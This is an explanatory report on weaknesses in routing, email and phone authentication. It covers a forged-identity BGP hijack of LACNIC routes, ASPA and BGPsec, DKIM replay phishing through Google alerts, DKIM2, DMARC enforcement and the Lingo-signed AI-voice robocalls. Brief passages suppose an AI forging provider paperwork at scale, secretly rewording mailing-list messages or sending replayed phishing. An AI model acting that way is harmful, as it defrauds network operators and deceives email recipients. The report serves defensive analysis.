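Sanjaya and Martinez (2026) told the conference in *RPKI vs Social Engineering Attack* that the false routes carried LACNIC's own network number as their origin. The next number on the path belonged to a small Indonesian internet provider, which APNIC calls AS X. The number after that belonged to the multinational provider, which passed the routes on to everyone else.

AS X was the natural suspect, so LACNIC took the case to APNIC, which contacted Indonesia's national registry, the body that had assigned the number. AS X turned out to be another victim, a small company that bought its connection from a local provider and had no dealings with the multinational. Someone had impersonated it, using forged documents and a domain name resembling its real one, and persuaded the multinational to open a BGP session, the link over which two networks exchange routes. The multinational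 closed the session once the registries and the real AS X had confirmed the fraud.

Four checks could have stopped the hijack, and only one of them involved a signature.

| Question | What the answer rested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May this origin announce this block? | Signed record | Not rejected, because the attacker had forged a suitable origin |
| Is the applicant really AS X? | Documents and a domain name | Accepted, because the provider did not verify them |
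| Does AS X carry LACNIC's traffic? | Apparently nothing | Not checked |
| Is the multinational AS X's provider? | Apparently nothing | Not checked |

APNIC concludes that the attacker exploited weak identity checks rather than bypassing RPKI. It also partly blames the spread of the false routes on networks that don't validate origins. That explanation doesn't fit the LACNIC routes well. The attacker had chosen an origin that would not make them invalid, so networks that did validate would have accepted them too.

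If the attacker were an AI, the documents would be the most important part of this case. This is an inference, since neither registry mentions AI and the fraud evidently worked without a sophisticated one. Such a fraud takes a lot of labour, because someone has to find a small company that won't notice, imitate its paperwork and answer a sales department's questions for as long as it takes. A language model can write convincing letters in any language and keep up hundreds of applications at once, and only one provider has to accept. It would still need money, a server and a provider careless enough to trust the papers, and better writing would not help it forge a cryptographic signature.

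APNIC advises providers to call the contact listed in the registry and to refuse letters of authorisation because they are easy to forge. A call to the registered number reaches the real AS X even if the forged letter is convincing.

### Signed lists of providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) addresses the last two questions in the table. The holder of a network number publishes a signed list of its providers, the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Other networks can then compare the paths they receive with these lists.

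The check relies on the usual shape of a path. A route climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between two peers (networks that exchange traffic as equals), and then descends from provider to customer. The draft standard, by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turns this into a procedure:

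1. Starting at the origin, the router takes each pair of neighbouring networks on the path and looks for the second in the first one's signed list. The answer is "provider", "not a provider" or "no list".
2. It counts how many networks the path could climb through before the first "not a provider". A missing list does not stop the count.
3. If the route came from a customer or a peer, the climb should cover the whole path. If it falls short, the route is invalid.
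4. If the route came from the router's own provider, the router also counts the possible descent, working from the near end of the path. The route is invalid if the climb and the descent together contain fewer networks than the path.
5. If the route passes but missing lists leave the answer uncertain, the result is "unknown", and the router treats the route as if it were valid.

In July 2025 the multinational received a path with two networks on it, LACNIC and AS X. If LACNIC had published a list without AS X on it, the climb would have stopped after one network. Because that is fewer than the two on the path, the multinational would have discarded the route, provided it ran the check, without anyone else having to do anything.

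Other combinations of lists would have given less protection. The table applies the draft's rules to the July path. The last two columns assume that the multinational had passed the route on anyway.

| Lists published by | The multinational | Its peers | Its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| AS X only | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| LACNIC only | Reject | Reject | Accept |
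| LACNIC and the multinational | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The customers do worst because a route from a provider may legitimately descend, and a missing list leaves room for an innocent explanation.

APNIC says that ASPA would have made the attack "far harder", and the table supports that, but the attack would still have been possible. In *ASPA at APNIC*, APNIC (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can add one of the victim's real providers to the forged path, which works if that provider has published no list of its own. APNIC considers this less attractive because it makes the path longer. But path length only matters between routes for blocks of the same size, so APNIC's argument depends on the victim's signed record setting a strict maximum prefix length, like the one Hetzner adopted after the Softaculous hijack.

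ASPA may also fail to detect a provider that hijacks its own customers. Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since customers have a contract with their provider and can sue or leave. The July case weakens this argument, because the attacker was using the number of a real internet provider, and any customers of AS X would have had no contract with the impostor.

The lists could also help with the forged papers. The draft advises providers to monitor whether their customers' lists include them. A provider could also refuse to open a session until the applicant's signed list names it. The July attacker would then have had to get into AS X's account at the registry, and forged letters to the multinational would have failed. The registry also has to know whom it is dealing with, so human judgement is still needed, but a forger could no longer look for the most careless provider.

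Almost no networks had such a list in July 2025. A review posted to NANOG, the mailing list of North American network operators, counted 87 networks with lists at the start of that year and 556 at the end. *Coordinating ASPA Publication* (Snijders, 2026) put the number of lists at about 2,400 in July 2026, and Zhang counted 4,136 networks with lists in mid-November, about 5% of the internet's networks. The registries for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific let their members publish lists, and the remaining two registries are due to follow by the end of 2026.

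Networks have been slower to check routes against these lists than to publish them. In July, APNIC described validation on the public internet as low, and many commercial routers did not yet support it. Few paths have enough lists to check. In *ASPA*, Bruijnzeels (2026) examined 700,000 paths leading up to networks that declare they have no providers. Of these paths, 93.7% had no lists covering them, and only 0.2% were fully valid.

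Wrong lists are also a danger. Bruijnzeels, who works at the European registry, describes a path to the registry's own meeting network that the check marked invalid because two networks had left a third off their lists. They regarded it as a peer, but it was acting as a provider for some of their traffic. Operators who see legitimate traffic rejected this way may well switch the check off.

The standard is nearly finished. By early August 2026, the working group had reached consensus on the verification draft by Azimov and colleagues, according to the draft's status page. But in September, *An Introduction to ASPA* (Martínez, 2026) still reminded operators that ASPA was not yet a standard and that details could change.

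### Why hardly anyone signs the whole path

BGPsec, a stronger design standardised in 2017, requires each network to sign the announcement itself before passing it on. The signature covers the number of the network that will receive the announcement. To send the July route, the attacker would have needed LACNIC's signature on an announcement addressed to AS X. LACNIC had never made one, so a router that required BGPsec would have rejected the path.

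Hardly any network has deployed BGPsec, largely because of its design. A router using BGPsec has to verify a signature for every network on every path, and make a new one for each neighbour it sends the route to. The global table holds about a million IPv4 routes, so if the average path had four networks, a router receiving the full table from one neighbour would have to verify about four million signatures. With ASPA, which Bruijnzeels's slides advertise as "No crypto in the router", a separate server verifies the signatures and gives the router a plain list to check routes against.

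BGPsec also requires support from every network on the path. If one doesn't support it, the signatures stop there and the route continues as ordinary BGP. Early adopters therefore gain very little. They have to keep accepting unsigned paths or lose contact with most of the internet, so an attacker can send an unsigned path. ASPA requires less adoption. If the victim publishes a list and one other network checks it, that network will catch a forged link next to the victim whenever the route arrives from a customer or peer.

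BGPsec is also worth less to operators because it does not catch route leaks. In a leak, a network passes on a genuine route to neighbours that should not have received it, so every signature on the route can be correct.

The cryptographic news of late 2026 makes a revival even less likely. BGPsec's standard signature scheme uses P-256, one of the curves now under suspicion. A P-256 signature takes about 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA takes 2,420. With ML-DSA, a path of four networks would need nearly 10,000 bytes of signatures instead of roughly 250.

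### Misdirected without seeing the false route

Origin validation is much more widespread than ASPA or BGPsec, but a network that validates still depends on the networks that carry its traffic onward. In February 2025 the carrier SEACOM held a correct route for a /16 block belonging to SingNet in Singapore. A company in the Philippines was announcing a /24 inside that block without authorisation. SEACOM found the /24 invalid and discarded it.

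SEACOM's traffic for those 256 addresses went to the Philippines anyway. SEACOM handed it to another carrier, Sparkle, expecting it to follow the /16 route to Singapore. Sparkle did not validate origins and had accepted the false /24 route, so it sent the traffic along that route instead. SEACOM's own routing table contained no sign of the problem because SEACOM had discarded the false route.

In *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a stealthy hijack. They confirmed the SEACOM case by tracing the route that packets actually took. It was probably a mistake, since SingNet's parent company is the main shareholder in the Philippine company's parent.

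To find more cases, they searched two months of daily routing tables from early 2025, covering more than 370 vantage points, for places where one network had only the correct route while another network on that route seemed to have accepted an invalid one. After removing duplicates, they had 110 incidents. Of these, 67 showed signs of sloppy but deliberate routing arrangements and 43 had no such explanation. Nobody knows how many were attacks. More than 40% of the incidents were visible from only one vantage point, so the true number of incidents is probably higher.

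They then simulated the whole internet as of March 2025, with 77,600 networks, of which they classified 7,275 as validating. For every combination of victim, target and hijacker, they worked out whether the victim's traffic to the target would go to the hijacker instead. These are their results for false routes to smaller blocks:

| Outcome | No network validates | Validation as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
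| Diverted, and the victim's router has the false route | 98.6% | 41.9% |
| Diverted, and the victim's router never sees it | 0% | 14.1% |
| Diverted in total | 98.6% | 56.0% |

Partial validation cuts the total hijack risk by more than 40% and hides about a quarter of what remains. Chen and colleagues emphasise that it raises the stealthy risk from zero to 14.1%, but as they also point out, validation does not create any of these hijacks, because the same traffic would have been diverted without it.

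The simulation flagged 95.9% of the 318 real incidents used to test it, though there was no good way to test for false alarms. It also covers only false routes that validation can detect. The forged origins in the LACNIC and Softaculous cases would have passed even if every network had validated routes.

The study also points to a limit of strict records. Even if Hetzner had published one before August 2026, some networks that rejected the false /24 could still have lost traffic further along the route, with no sign of it in their own routing tables.

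More validation should eventually solve this problem. In the simulation, adding another 10% of networks reduced the stealthy risk to about 10%, and it fell to almost nothing once more than 40% of networks validated. In the comments on APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025), a reader suggested that, in the meantime, a validating network could block traffic to any address covered by a route it has rejected. Chen replied that this would work, but that operators generally consider it too aggressive and that attackers could abuse it to cause outages.

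### Signed routes and the networks that enforce them

Signed records covered 57.1% of IPv4 blocks in March 2025. Ipregistry's figure for July 2026 is about 67%, which suggests the share is growing, though it was counted differently. Routers still accept routes for the rest, and Snijders argued in a comment on APNIC's article about the LACNIC case that they will have to keep doing so, because if a registry lost its records by mistake, networks that refused unsigned routes would cut themselves off from every network those records covered.

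Far fewer networks enforce the records. The 7,275 in the simulation are about 9% of all networks, and that count is generous because it includes any network that at least one of three surveys identified as validating. Of these, 6,655 came from a single survey. Earlier estimates ranged from several hundred to just over three thousand. But a large carrier that rejects an invalid route also keeps it from many smaller networks, so the share of networks understates the effect of enforcement.

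Operators have reasons to hesitate. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 blocks a day were invalid between January 2023 and July 2024. Often the cause was innocent, such as a company leasing out addresses and forgetting to update the record. About 3% of the invalid blocks were unreachable from at least one of the places tested. When two widely used detection systems flagged invalid blocks as hijacks, more than 80% of the alarms were for harmless mistakes. A five-minute hijack like the last one against LACNIC is easy to miss among so many false alarms.

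## The Google-signed phishing of April 2025: genuine email sent on to the wrong people

Email also has signature checks, and as with routing, many more organisations publish the records than enforce the checks. But a phishing campaign in April 2025 got through even where the strictest rules were in force. Google composed and signed a security alert that included some of the attacker's text, and sent it only to the attacker, who passed it on to the victims. Google's signature still verified because an email signature doesn't cover the address to which a server delivers the message.

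### What the three checks cover

Suppose a museum emails Lena a ticket, and the message carries two sets of addresses. Lena's mail program shows the headers, which include the From and To lines. The mail servers use a separate "envelope", which has a sender address for error reports and a recipient address for delivery. The two sets don't have to match, just as a letter can name someone other than the person on its envelope.

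| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Envelope sender | bounces@museum.example |
| Envelope recipient | lena@post.example |
| From line | tickets@museum.example |
| To line | lena@post.example |
| Subject | Your ticket for Saturday |
| Body | Show the number 4471 at the door. |

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is the oldest of the three checks Lena's mail server can run. The museum publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Lena's server looks up the list for the domain on the envelope and checks whether the server delivering the message is on it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues stress in *From Matrix to Metrics* that SPF tests only the envelope sender. A fraudster can put their own domain on the envelope and the museum's on the From line, and the message will pass SPF.

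With DKIM, the museum's server signs the body and whichever headers it chooses. Lena's server fetches the museum's public key from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed 4471 to 4472, the check fails. But any domain can sign any message, so a valid signature may come from a domain unrelated to the From line. If a message has no signature, Lena's server can't tell whether it is forged or the museum just doesn't sign its mail.

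Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) ties the other two checks to the From line. The message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that belongs to the same organisation as the one on the From line. The museum can publish a policy for messages that fail. With "none" it expresses no preference, with "quarantine" it marks them as suspicious, and with "reject" it declares that they are not genuine uses of its name. The receiving server can ignore the policy.

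| Check | What Lena's server compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The delivering server with the list for the envelope sender's domain | The From line and the content |
| DKIM | The body and chosen headers with the signature | Whether the signer matches the From line, and the whole envelope |
| DMARC | The domain on the From line with a domain that passed SPF or DKIM | The name before the @, the display name, lookalike domains, the content and the delivery address |

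Together these checks are good at stopping strangers from forging a domain's address. If a stranger writes to Lena as tickets@museum.example, the message has no museum signature and comes from a server that isn't on the museum's list. It fails DMARC, and under a "reject" policy Lena never sees it. But Herr and Levine (2026) warn in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, not that the message is safe or welcome. The checks also don't protect a message on its way to the right server, so they didn't help the sender whose emails went missing during the July 2025 hijack.

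### Why the delivery address is missing

If Lena's server passes the ticket on unchanged to Neal, only the envelope changes, and the museum's signature still verifies. This is useful because many people have old addresses that forward to new ones, and a signature that covered the delivery address would break on every forwarded message. DKIM's designers deliberately separated it from the transport of messages, according to Kucherawy, who later proposed an optional way to tie a signature to particular recipients. The original specification described how someone could therefore resend a signed message to other people, which is now called a replay attack, but offered no remedy.

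The danger seemed small because editing the signed text of an email invalidates its signature. Word to the Wise's *DKIM replay attacks* (2014) gives the example of an email from PayPal. A recipient can forward it to strangers with PayPal's signature intact, but a phisher would seem to gain little from that, because the signed text has to stay as PayPal wrote it.

That reasoning assumes that the phisher could not influence what PayPal signed. Spammers easily got round this by opening an account with a reputable email provider, writing the spam themselves and having the provider sign it. Chuang (2023) says in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* that replay was only a hypothetical concern when engineers were developing DKIM but has since become common. Those spammers wanted to benefit from the provider's good reputation with spam filters. The phishers of April 2025 also wanted readers to believe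 that Google had written the email.

### A subpoena from Google

Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, received one of the emails and described it on X. It came from no-reply@google.com and claimed that law enforcement had served a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. A link led to an imitation of Google's support pages, and from there to a copy of its sign-in page that collected passwords. Both were on sites.google.com, where anyone with a Google account can publish a website. The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025) quotes Johnson as saying that Gmail showed the email without any warning and placed it in the same conversation as real security alerts. The British consumer organisation Which? noted that the email had got past Google's scam filters.

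Google sends an alert when an application gains access to someone's account, and at the time the alert repeated the application's name in full. The attacker had registered an application with the phishing message as its name. Google's system put that text into an alert, signed it and sent it to the attacker's own address.

EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*, which began with a call from a shaken friend of its author, gives the results of the checks when a copy reached Gmail:

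| Check | Domain it applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The forwarding service | Pass |
| DKIM | accounts.google.com | Pass |
| DMARC | accounts.google.com | Pass, because of the DKIM result |

All three results were correct. The forwarding service had delivered the message, Google had signed it and nobody had changed the signed parts. The message headers in Abnormal AI's *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025) show that Google had published the strictest DMARC policy, "reject", for that domain. The policy made no difference because it applies only to messages that fail DMARC.

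The only visible clue was in the message details, where Gmail showed that accounts.google.com had signed the email but an unrelated domain had mailed it. Few people open those details, and a legitimately forwarded email can show the same mismatch. The To line contained the attacker's address, which might have helped, but Gmail displayed the recipient as "me".

Abnormal AI found that some copies did fail the signature check. Microsoft's servers, which received the message after several other stops, could no longer verify Google's signature and marked the message as a forgery. The firm doesn't explain why, but most likely a server along the way had altered something the signature covered. If so, Microsoft's users were protected by accident. Even then, earlier servers had attached a record that the message had passed their checks, and some mail systems trust such records.

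*DKIM Replay Attack Exploits Google Infrastructure in Sophisticated Phishing Scheme* reports that Google first closed Johnson's bug report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". That was defensible for DKIM, which had worked as designed, but less so for an alert that let a stranger insert a whole letter. Google soon changed its mind and told The Hacker News that it had introduced protections against this kind of abuse. In comments on its article, EasyDMARC says that Google has since limited what an application's name can contain, but that other gaps remain.

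None of these accounts mentions an AI or gives the number of recipients. The method would work as well for an AI as for a human phisher, because it requires only a trusted company whose automatic messages include text that a stranger has typed. The attacker doesn't have to steal a signing key or break the cryptography.

### The same trick with PayPal and Apple

Kaseya's *DKIM replay attacks exposed* describes similar scams that the email filter INKY detected in genuine notices from PayPal and Apple. In the PayPal case, the scammer's message and phone number appeared where the seller's name should have been in a real notice about a disputed payment. An Apple subscription confirmation greeted its reader with "Dear, To cancel Call", followed by a phone number. People who called risked giving away their payment details or installing software that let the scammers control their computers.

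SPF failed for these messages because the scammers' servers were not on PayPal's or Apple's lists. DMARC still passed because a matching DKIM signature is enough. As in the Google case, the companies' systems had signed whatever a customer typed into a form.

Kaseya advises readers to check whether the To line contains their own address, because in these scams it still showed the scammer's. This check is useful for account notices, which companies normally address to the account holder. It is less useful for mailing lists and blind copies, which often don't show the recipient's address either. A mail program could check automatically for notices from banks and payment companies, and show the full address instead of "me".

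EasyDMARC recommends that high-risk domains replace their DKIM keys every 30 days or less, so that old signatures stop verifying. That limits how long a captured message stays useful, but it would not stop a phisher who resends it the same afternoon. Chuang makes the same objection to short-lived signatures in general, and finds drawbacks in the other simple remedies too. A signature that covered the delivery address would expose replays, but it would also fail on every honestly forwarded message. A large provider could count how often the same signature arrives, but mailing lists also produce many identical copies, and a single replayed message looks exactly like a legitimate one.

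### How DKIM2 would record the journey

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, is developing a replacement called DKIM2. The ninth revision of its main specification came out on 1 November 2026. In it, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, deal with forwarding by having each organisation that handles a message add a signature of its own. Suppose the museum had sent Lena's ticket to an old college address that forwards to the current one:

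1. The museum's server signs the message together with the time and both envelope addresses. The signed record shows that the museum sent it to lena@college.example.
2. The college's server verifies the message and forwards it. It adds a second signature, which records that the college sent it on to lena@post.example.
3. Lena's current server checks that the last recorded recipient is exactly the address to which it is delivering the message. It also checks that each sender in the chain matches the recipient before it, that no signature is more than 14 days old, and that all the signatures verify.

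The next table applies these rules to a genuine Google alert.

| What happens to the alert | DKIM and DMARC today | DKIM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google delivers it to the account holder | Pass | Pass |
| Someone sends it on unchanged and adds no signature | Pass | Fail, because the recipient doesn't match |
| Someone sends it on unchanged and signs as a forwarder | Pass | Pass, with the forwarder's domain on record |
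| Someone changes a word and hides the change | Fail | Fail |
| Someone changes a word, declares the change and signs | Fail | Pass, with the change on record |

The second row describes the April 2025 attack, which would fail under DKIM2. The third row shows the limit of that protection. Google sent the alert to the attacker, so the attacker was a legitimate recipient and could sign as a forwarder, just as the college did. The receiving server can't verify the forwarder's motive, but it gets proof of which domain passed the message on and can refuse mail from that domain once enough people complain.

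Clayton and colleagues claim only that DKIM2 makes replay "much more difficult". Under their rules, a forwarder that sends a message to more than one address must declare this in its signature. If a large provider sees many copies of the same original, all through one forwarder that didn't declare them, it can treat them as a replay. Clayton and colleagues admit that counting copies doesn't help a system that sees only one. Counting would therefore work well against bulk spam but poorly against a message meant for one person, which is the more relevant case for covert manipulation.

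An earlier plan might have helped more. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) suggested marking messages meant for a single recipient, such as login codes, so that mailing lists would not distribute them. Later drafts included flags that let senders ask forwarders not to change a message or send out multiple copies, but the working group had removed both flags by the seventh revision. Without such a flag, Google has no standard way to mark a security alert as meant for one recipient.

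DKIM2 also treats altered messages differently. Today a mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks the author's signature, so mail servers receive many harmless messages with broken signatures. An AI that controlled a mailing list's server could change the wording of members' messages, and the broken signatures would look like the usual ones. With DKIM2, the list's server would have to attach instructions for undoing its changes, which the recipient's server could use to reconstruct the original. If the list's server didn't declare its changes, the message would fail verification.

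However, a message with declared changes passes, as the table's last row shows. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass does not indicate whether the changes are harmless. The declaration would help a recipient only if the mail program displayed the changes or a filter examined them, and the specification lets each mail provider decide whether to do so. An organisation can also declare that it can't reconstruct the original message, for example because its security filter removed a dangerous attachment. Such a message does not count as fully verified, but a provider that has a contract with the organisation may accept it anyway.

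DKIM2 does not protect against changes made before the first signature. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) tells organisations to sign a message only when it leaves their own systems, so a program on an internal mail server could still edit the text before signing, as it can with DKIM.

### When a company signs a stranger's words

Even with a complete and accurate DKIM2 record, the April alert would have contained the attacker's text under Google's signature. The record would show that Google had first sent the alert to somebody else, but not which sentences Google had written and which it had copied from a form. A company that lets customers send notices to other people, as an invoicing service must, may deliver a scammer's words directly to the victim, without any forwarding, in a message that passes every DKIM2 check.

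Only the company can fix this, by limiting what customers can enter and by making it obvious which words the customers wrote. An application's name rarely needs more than a few dozen characters and never needs a link. Apple could refuse a phone number as a customer's name. But sellers and people who send documents sometimes have good reason to include a note. The company then has to judge from the content whether the note is fraudulent, and a well-written lie is harder to filter out than a misplaced phone number.

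### What the transition would require

DKIM2 is still a draft, and it would have to work alongside the old system for years. Herr recommends that senders use both kinds of signature until DKIM2 is nearly universal. As long as a receiving server accepts the old signature on its own, a replayed message can pass as it does today. Older forwarders add no signature, so DKIM2 would reject the legitimate mail they pass on. Gondwana and colleagues suggest that a mail provider track which addresses forward to each customer and make exceptions for those addresses. The signed record can also reveal a person's forwarding arrangements, so Herr advises forwarders to use aliases.

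In 2023 Chuang considered an idea much like DKIM2, in which each forwarder would sign the message and name the next destination. The objection at the time was that upgrading all the world's mail servers would take an "essentially infinite" time. Chuang, who works at Google, is now one of DKIM2's three designers.

The new design is better prepared for a signature algorithm being broken. It supports ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, and lets a sender attach two signatures of different kinds and require both to verify. But it still allows 1,024-bit RSA keys, the size that Google DeepMind's agents made easier to attack in the same month as the ninth revision. Operators of receiving servers may refuse keys they consider too short, and would be wise to do so.

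### Published policies and enforced ones

Even DMARC, a simpler change, has spread slowly. According to Länge and colleagues, fewer than 5% of domains had a DMARC policy in measurements made before 2019. By 2025 about half of the million most popular domains had one, but fewer than 20% told receiving servers to quarantine or reject forgeries.

Two counts from the summer of 2026 show the same gap. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the records of the top million domains on 18 July. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, reports a scan of nearly all of the top 100,000 on 14 August. Berezin and Chenard both work for companies in the email business, but the records are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

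| | Top million, July 2026 (Berezin) | Top 100,000, August 2026 (Chenard) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a DMARC policy | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Enforce it, among those that publish | 46.9% | 64.0% |
| Enforce it, among all domains | 21.5% | 37.2% |

The last row, which follows from the other two, matters most to someone who receives a forged email. The owners of almost four-fifths of the top million domains have not asked receiving servers to quarantine or reject every message that fails DMARC checks. The top 100,000 do better, which fits earlier findings that popular domains adopt DMARC more often. Both studies count domains rather than messages. A few large companies send much of the world's email, so the protected share of messages could be quite different.

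Big mailbox providers caused some of the growth in published policies by requiring them. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to their users would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Länge and colleagues say the rules took effect in February 2024 at Yahoo and June 2024 at Google, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Mail that breaks the rules may go to the spam folder or bounce. These companies can set such rules because so many people use their mail services. Google and Microsoft alone receive the mail of more than a third of popular domains.

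But the rules accept a policy of "none", and many domain owners published nothing stricter. Berezin found a clear jump in published policies after the 2024 rules but no matching rise in enforcement, and the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July count. The most common record contains only a policy of "none". It appears on 58,064 domains, and on another 32,682 without its final semicolon. Together these records make up about a fifth of all published policies, and they don't request the reports that would tell the owner about forgeries. In the smaller group, Chenard found that a similar share, 20.7%, requested no reports.

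A fall of less than half a point in a month could simply mean that new domains were starting with "none", which is sensible, so "plateau" may be too gloomy a word. Länge and colleagues followed the top 100,000 domains daily for eight months and found them moving towards stricter settings. Still, the sender rules clearly did more to get policies published than to get them enforced. The rules also made SPF and DKIM a condition of sending bulk mail to the largest providers, which helps filters tell senders apart.

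Domain owners have a good reason to hesitate over a strict policy, which can block their own mail when a forwarder or mailing list breaks the signature. Mimecast's *DMARC is now a Proposed IETF Standard* notes that the 2026 standard discourages "reject" for such mail and directs receiving servers to quarantine it instead. Small operators also worry about being filtered out altogether. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family use, reported that Google already sends much of their mail to spam and feared that a stricter policy would make this worse.

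The large providers could use the same power to spread DKIM2, and two of its three designers work for Google and Yahoo. Requiring senders to add the new signatures would probably work quickly, as the 2024 rules did. But DKIM2 protects against replay only if the receiving server compares the recorded recipient with the real one and refuses the message when they differ. The providers would have to impose that rule on themselves and accept complaints from customers whose old forwarding addresses had stopped working.

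## The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024: a false caller number vouched for by a carrier

Large mailbox providers pushed email senders into signing their mail, whereas US law has required carriers, with some exceptions, to sign phone calls since 30 June 2021. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a recorded call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Their screens showed the number of a household that had nothing to do with the call. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed many of the calls with the highest rating, which is supposed to mean that the carrier has verified the caller's right to use the number, but Lingo had not checked this.

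### What the carrier signs

The caller's equipment supplies the number on the recipient's screen, much as the sender of an email supplies the From line. Callers often have a good reason to show a different number from the one they are using. A company with a hundred lines may want customers to see and call back its main number, and American rules allow this. But a fraudster can show a bank's number in the same way.

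STIR/SHAKEN adds a signed statement about the caller's right to the number shown. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, oversees its use. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) outlines the process, which works like this:

1. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network, writes the statement. It contains the caller's number, the number called, the time, and a rating of A, B or C.
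2. The carrier signs the statement with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its certificate.
3. Any carriers along the route pass the statement on with the call.
4. The recipient's carrier fetches the certificate, checks the signature and compares the signed numbers with those on the call.
5. Its software uses the rating, along with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

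The statement includes the number called and the time, so a call to someone else that reuses an old statement will fail the check. DKIM doesn't protect against such reuse, so the phishers of April 2025 could forward a genuine Google alert and still pass the check.

The ratings, officially called attestation levels, depend on three questions:

| Rating | Did this carrier put the call onto the network? | Can it identify its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
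|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not; it may have received the call from abroad | No | No |

The caller does not sign anything. A valid signature proves which carrier gave the rating, but the recipient's carrier has to trust that the rating is correct. Under the industry standard, it is "up to service provider policy" to decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number.

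The statement can also get lost on the way. It travels in a field of the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls on networks that use internet technology. Older telephone switches use different signalling that has no room for it, so the statement disappears if a call crosses one of them, even if the rest of the route is modern. A later carrier may sign the call again, but it doesn't know the caller and can honestly give only a C. The FCC is concerned that some carriers deliberately choose old equipment to get rid of the statement. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed requiring carriers with older networks to adopt other ways of authenticating the caller's number.

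### How a stranger's number got an A

The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted responsibility for the calls. According to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024), he needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording. In it, the imitation Biden dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary doesn't stop anyone from voting then.

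The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a May notice proposing a fine, traces the calls through several companies. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life sent the calls to Lingo. The calls showed a number belonging to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign for voters to write in Biden's name. Anyone who recognised the number would have connected it with Biden's supporters.

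Life, an established Lingo customer, had some numbers from Lingo and a type of connection that let it show numbers from other carriers. Lingo could check its own numbers in its records, but for the others it relied on a one-page form it had drafted. In July 2021, Life had ticked a box on this form to certify that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers used. Two and a half years later, relying on that form, Lingo gave an A to calls showing a number that had no connection with Life or Kramer.

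Lingo's explanations changed. In February 2024 it told the FCC that its switch had "inadvertently" given the calls an A. Five weeks later it said this was its policy for customers who had signed the form. In the settlement it also pointed to its past research on Life and to 16 years of Life's calling patterns. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting a customer, but they don't show who owns a particular number.

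### Counting the calls

The FCC's documents contain four different counts:

| Number of calls | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9,581 | All calls carrying the message on 21 January, as reported by Life |
| 3,978 | The calls among these that Lingo put onto the network, all with an A |
| 2,000 | The calls among Lingo's that FCC staff verified |
| 13,235 | Calls from Life showing the household's number that Lingo says it signed with an A |

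Lingo therefore handled about 42% of the 9,581 calls. The other 5,603 presumably reached the network through other carriers, which the settlement does not name.

The last figure is harder to explain because it is larger than the total. Lingo disclosed it on 15 May 2024, about a week before the FCC voted on the notice, which left the FCC no time to check it. It may include calls that never connected, since the settlement describes the 3,978 as completed calls. The settlement, three months after the disclosure, still used the two smaller figures, 9,581 and 3,978.

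The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. According to the FCC (2024), this was the first action of its kind. The agency began separate proceedings against Kramer the same day.

In August Lingo settled for half that amount, or about $250 for each of its 3,978 calls, payable in four instalments over a year. The agreement, the FCC's second *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), also imposes a compliance plan that runs until August 2027. Lingo admitted only the facts about how it had signed the calls.

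Most importantly, Lingo may give an A only if it supplied the caller's number itself. This is stricter than the industry standard, which also accepts evidence that a customer is allowed to use another carrier's number. Lingo must also collect documents that confirm the identity and address of any customer who buys the type of connection Life had. It must check another carrier's record of cooperating with investigations before carrying that carrier's calls. It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for calls.

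### The number and the voice

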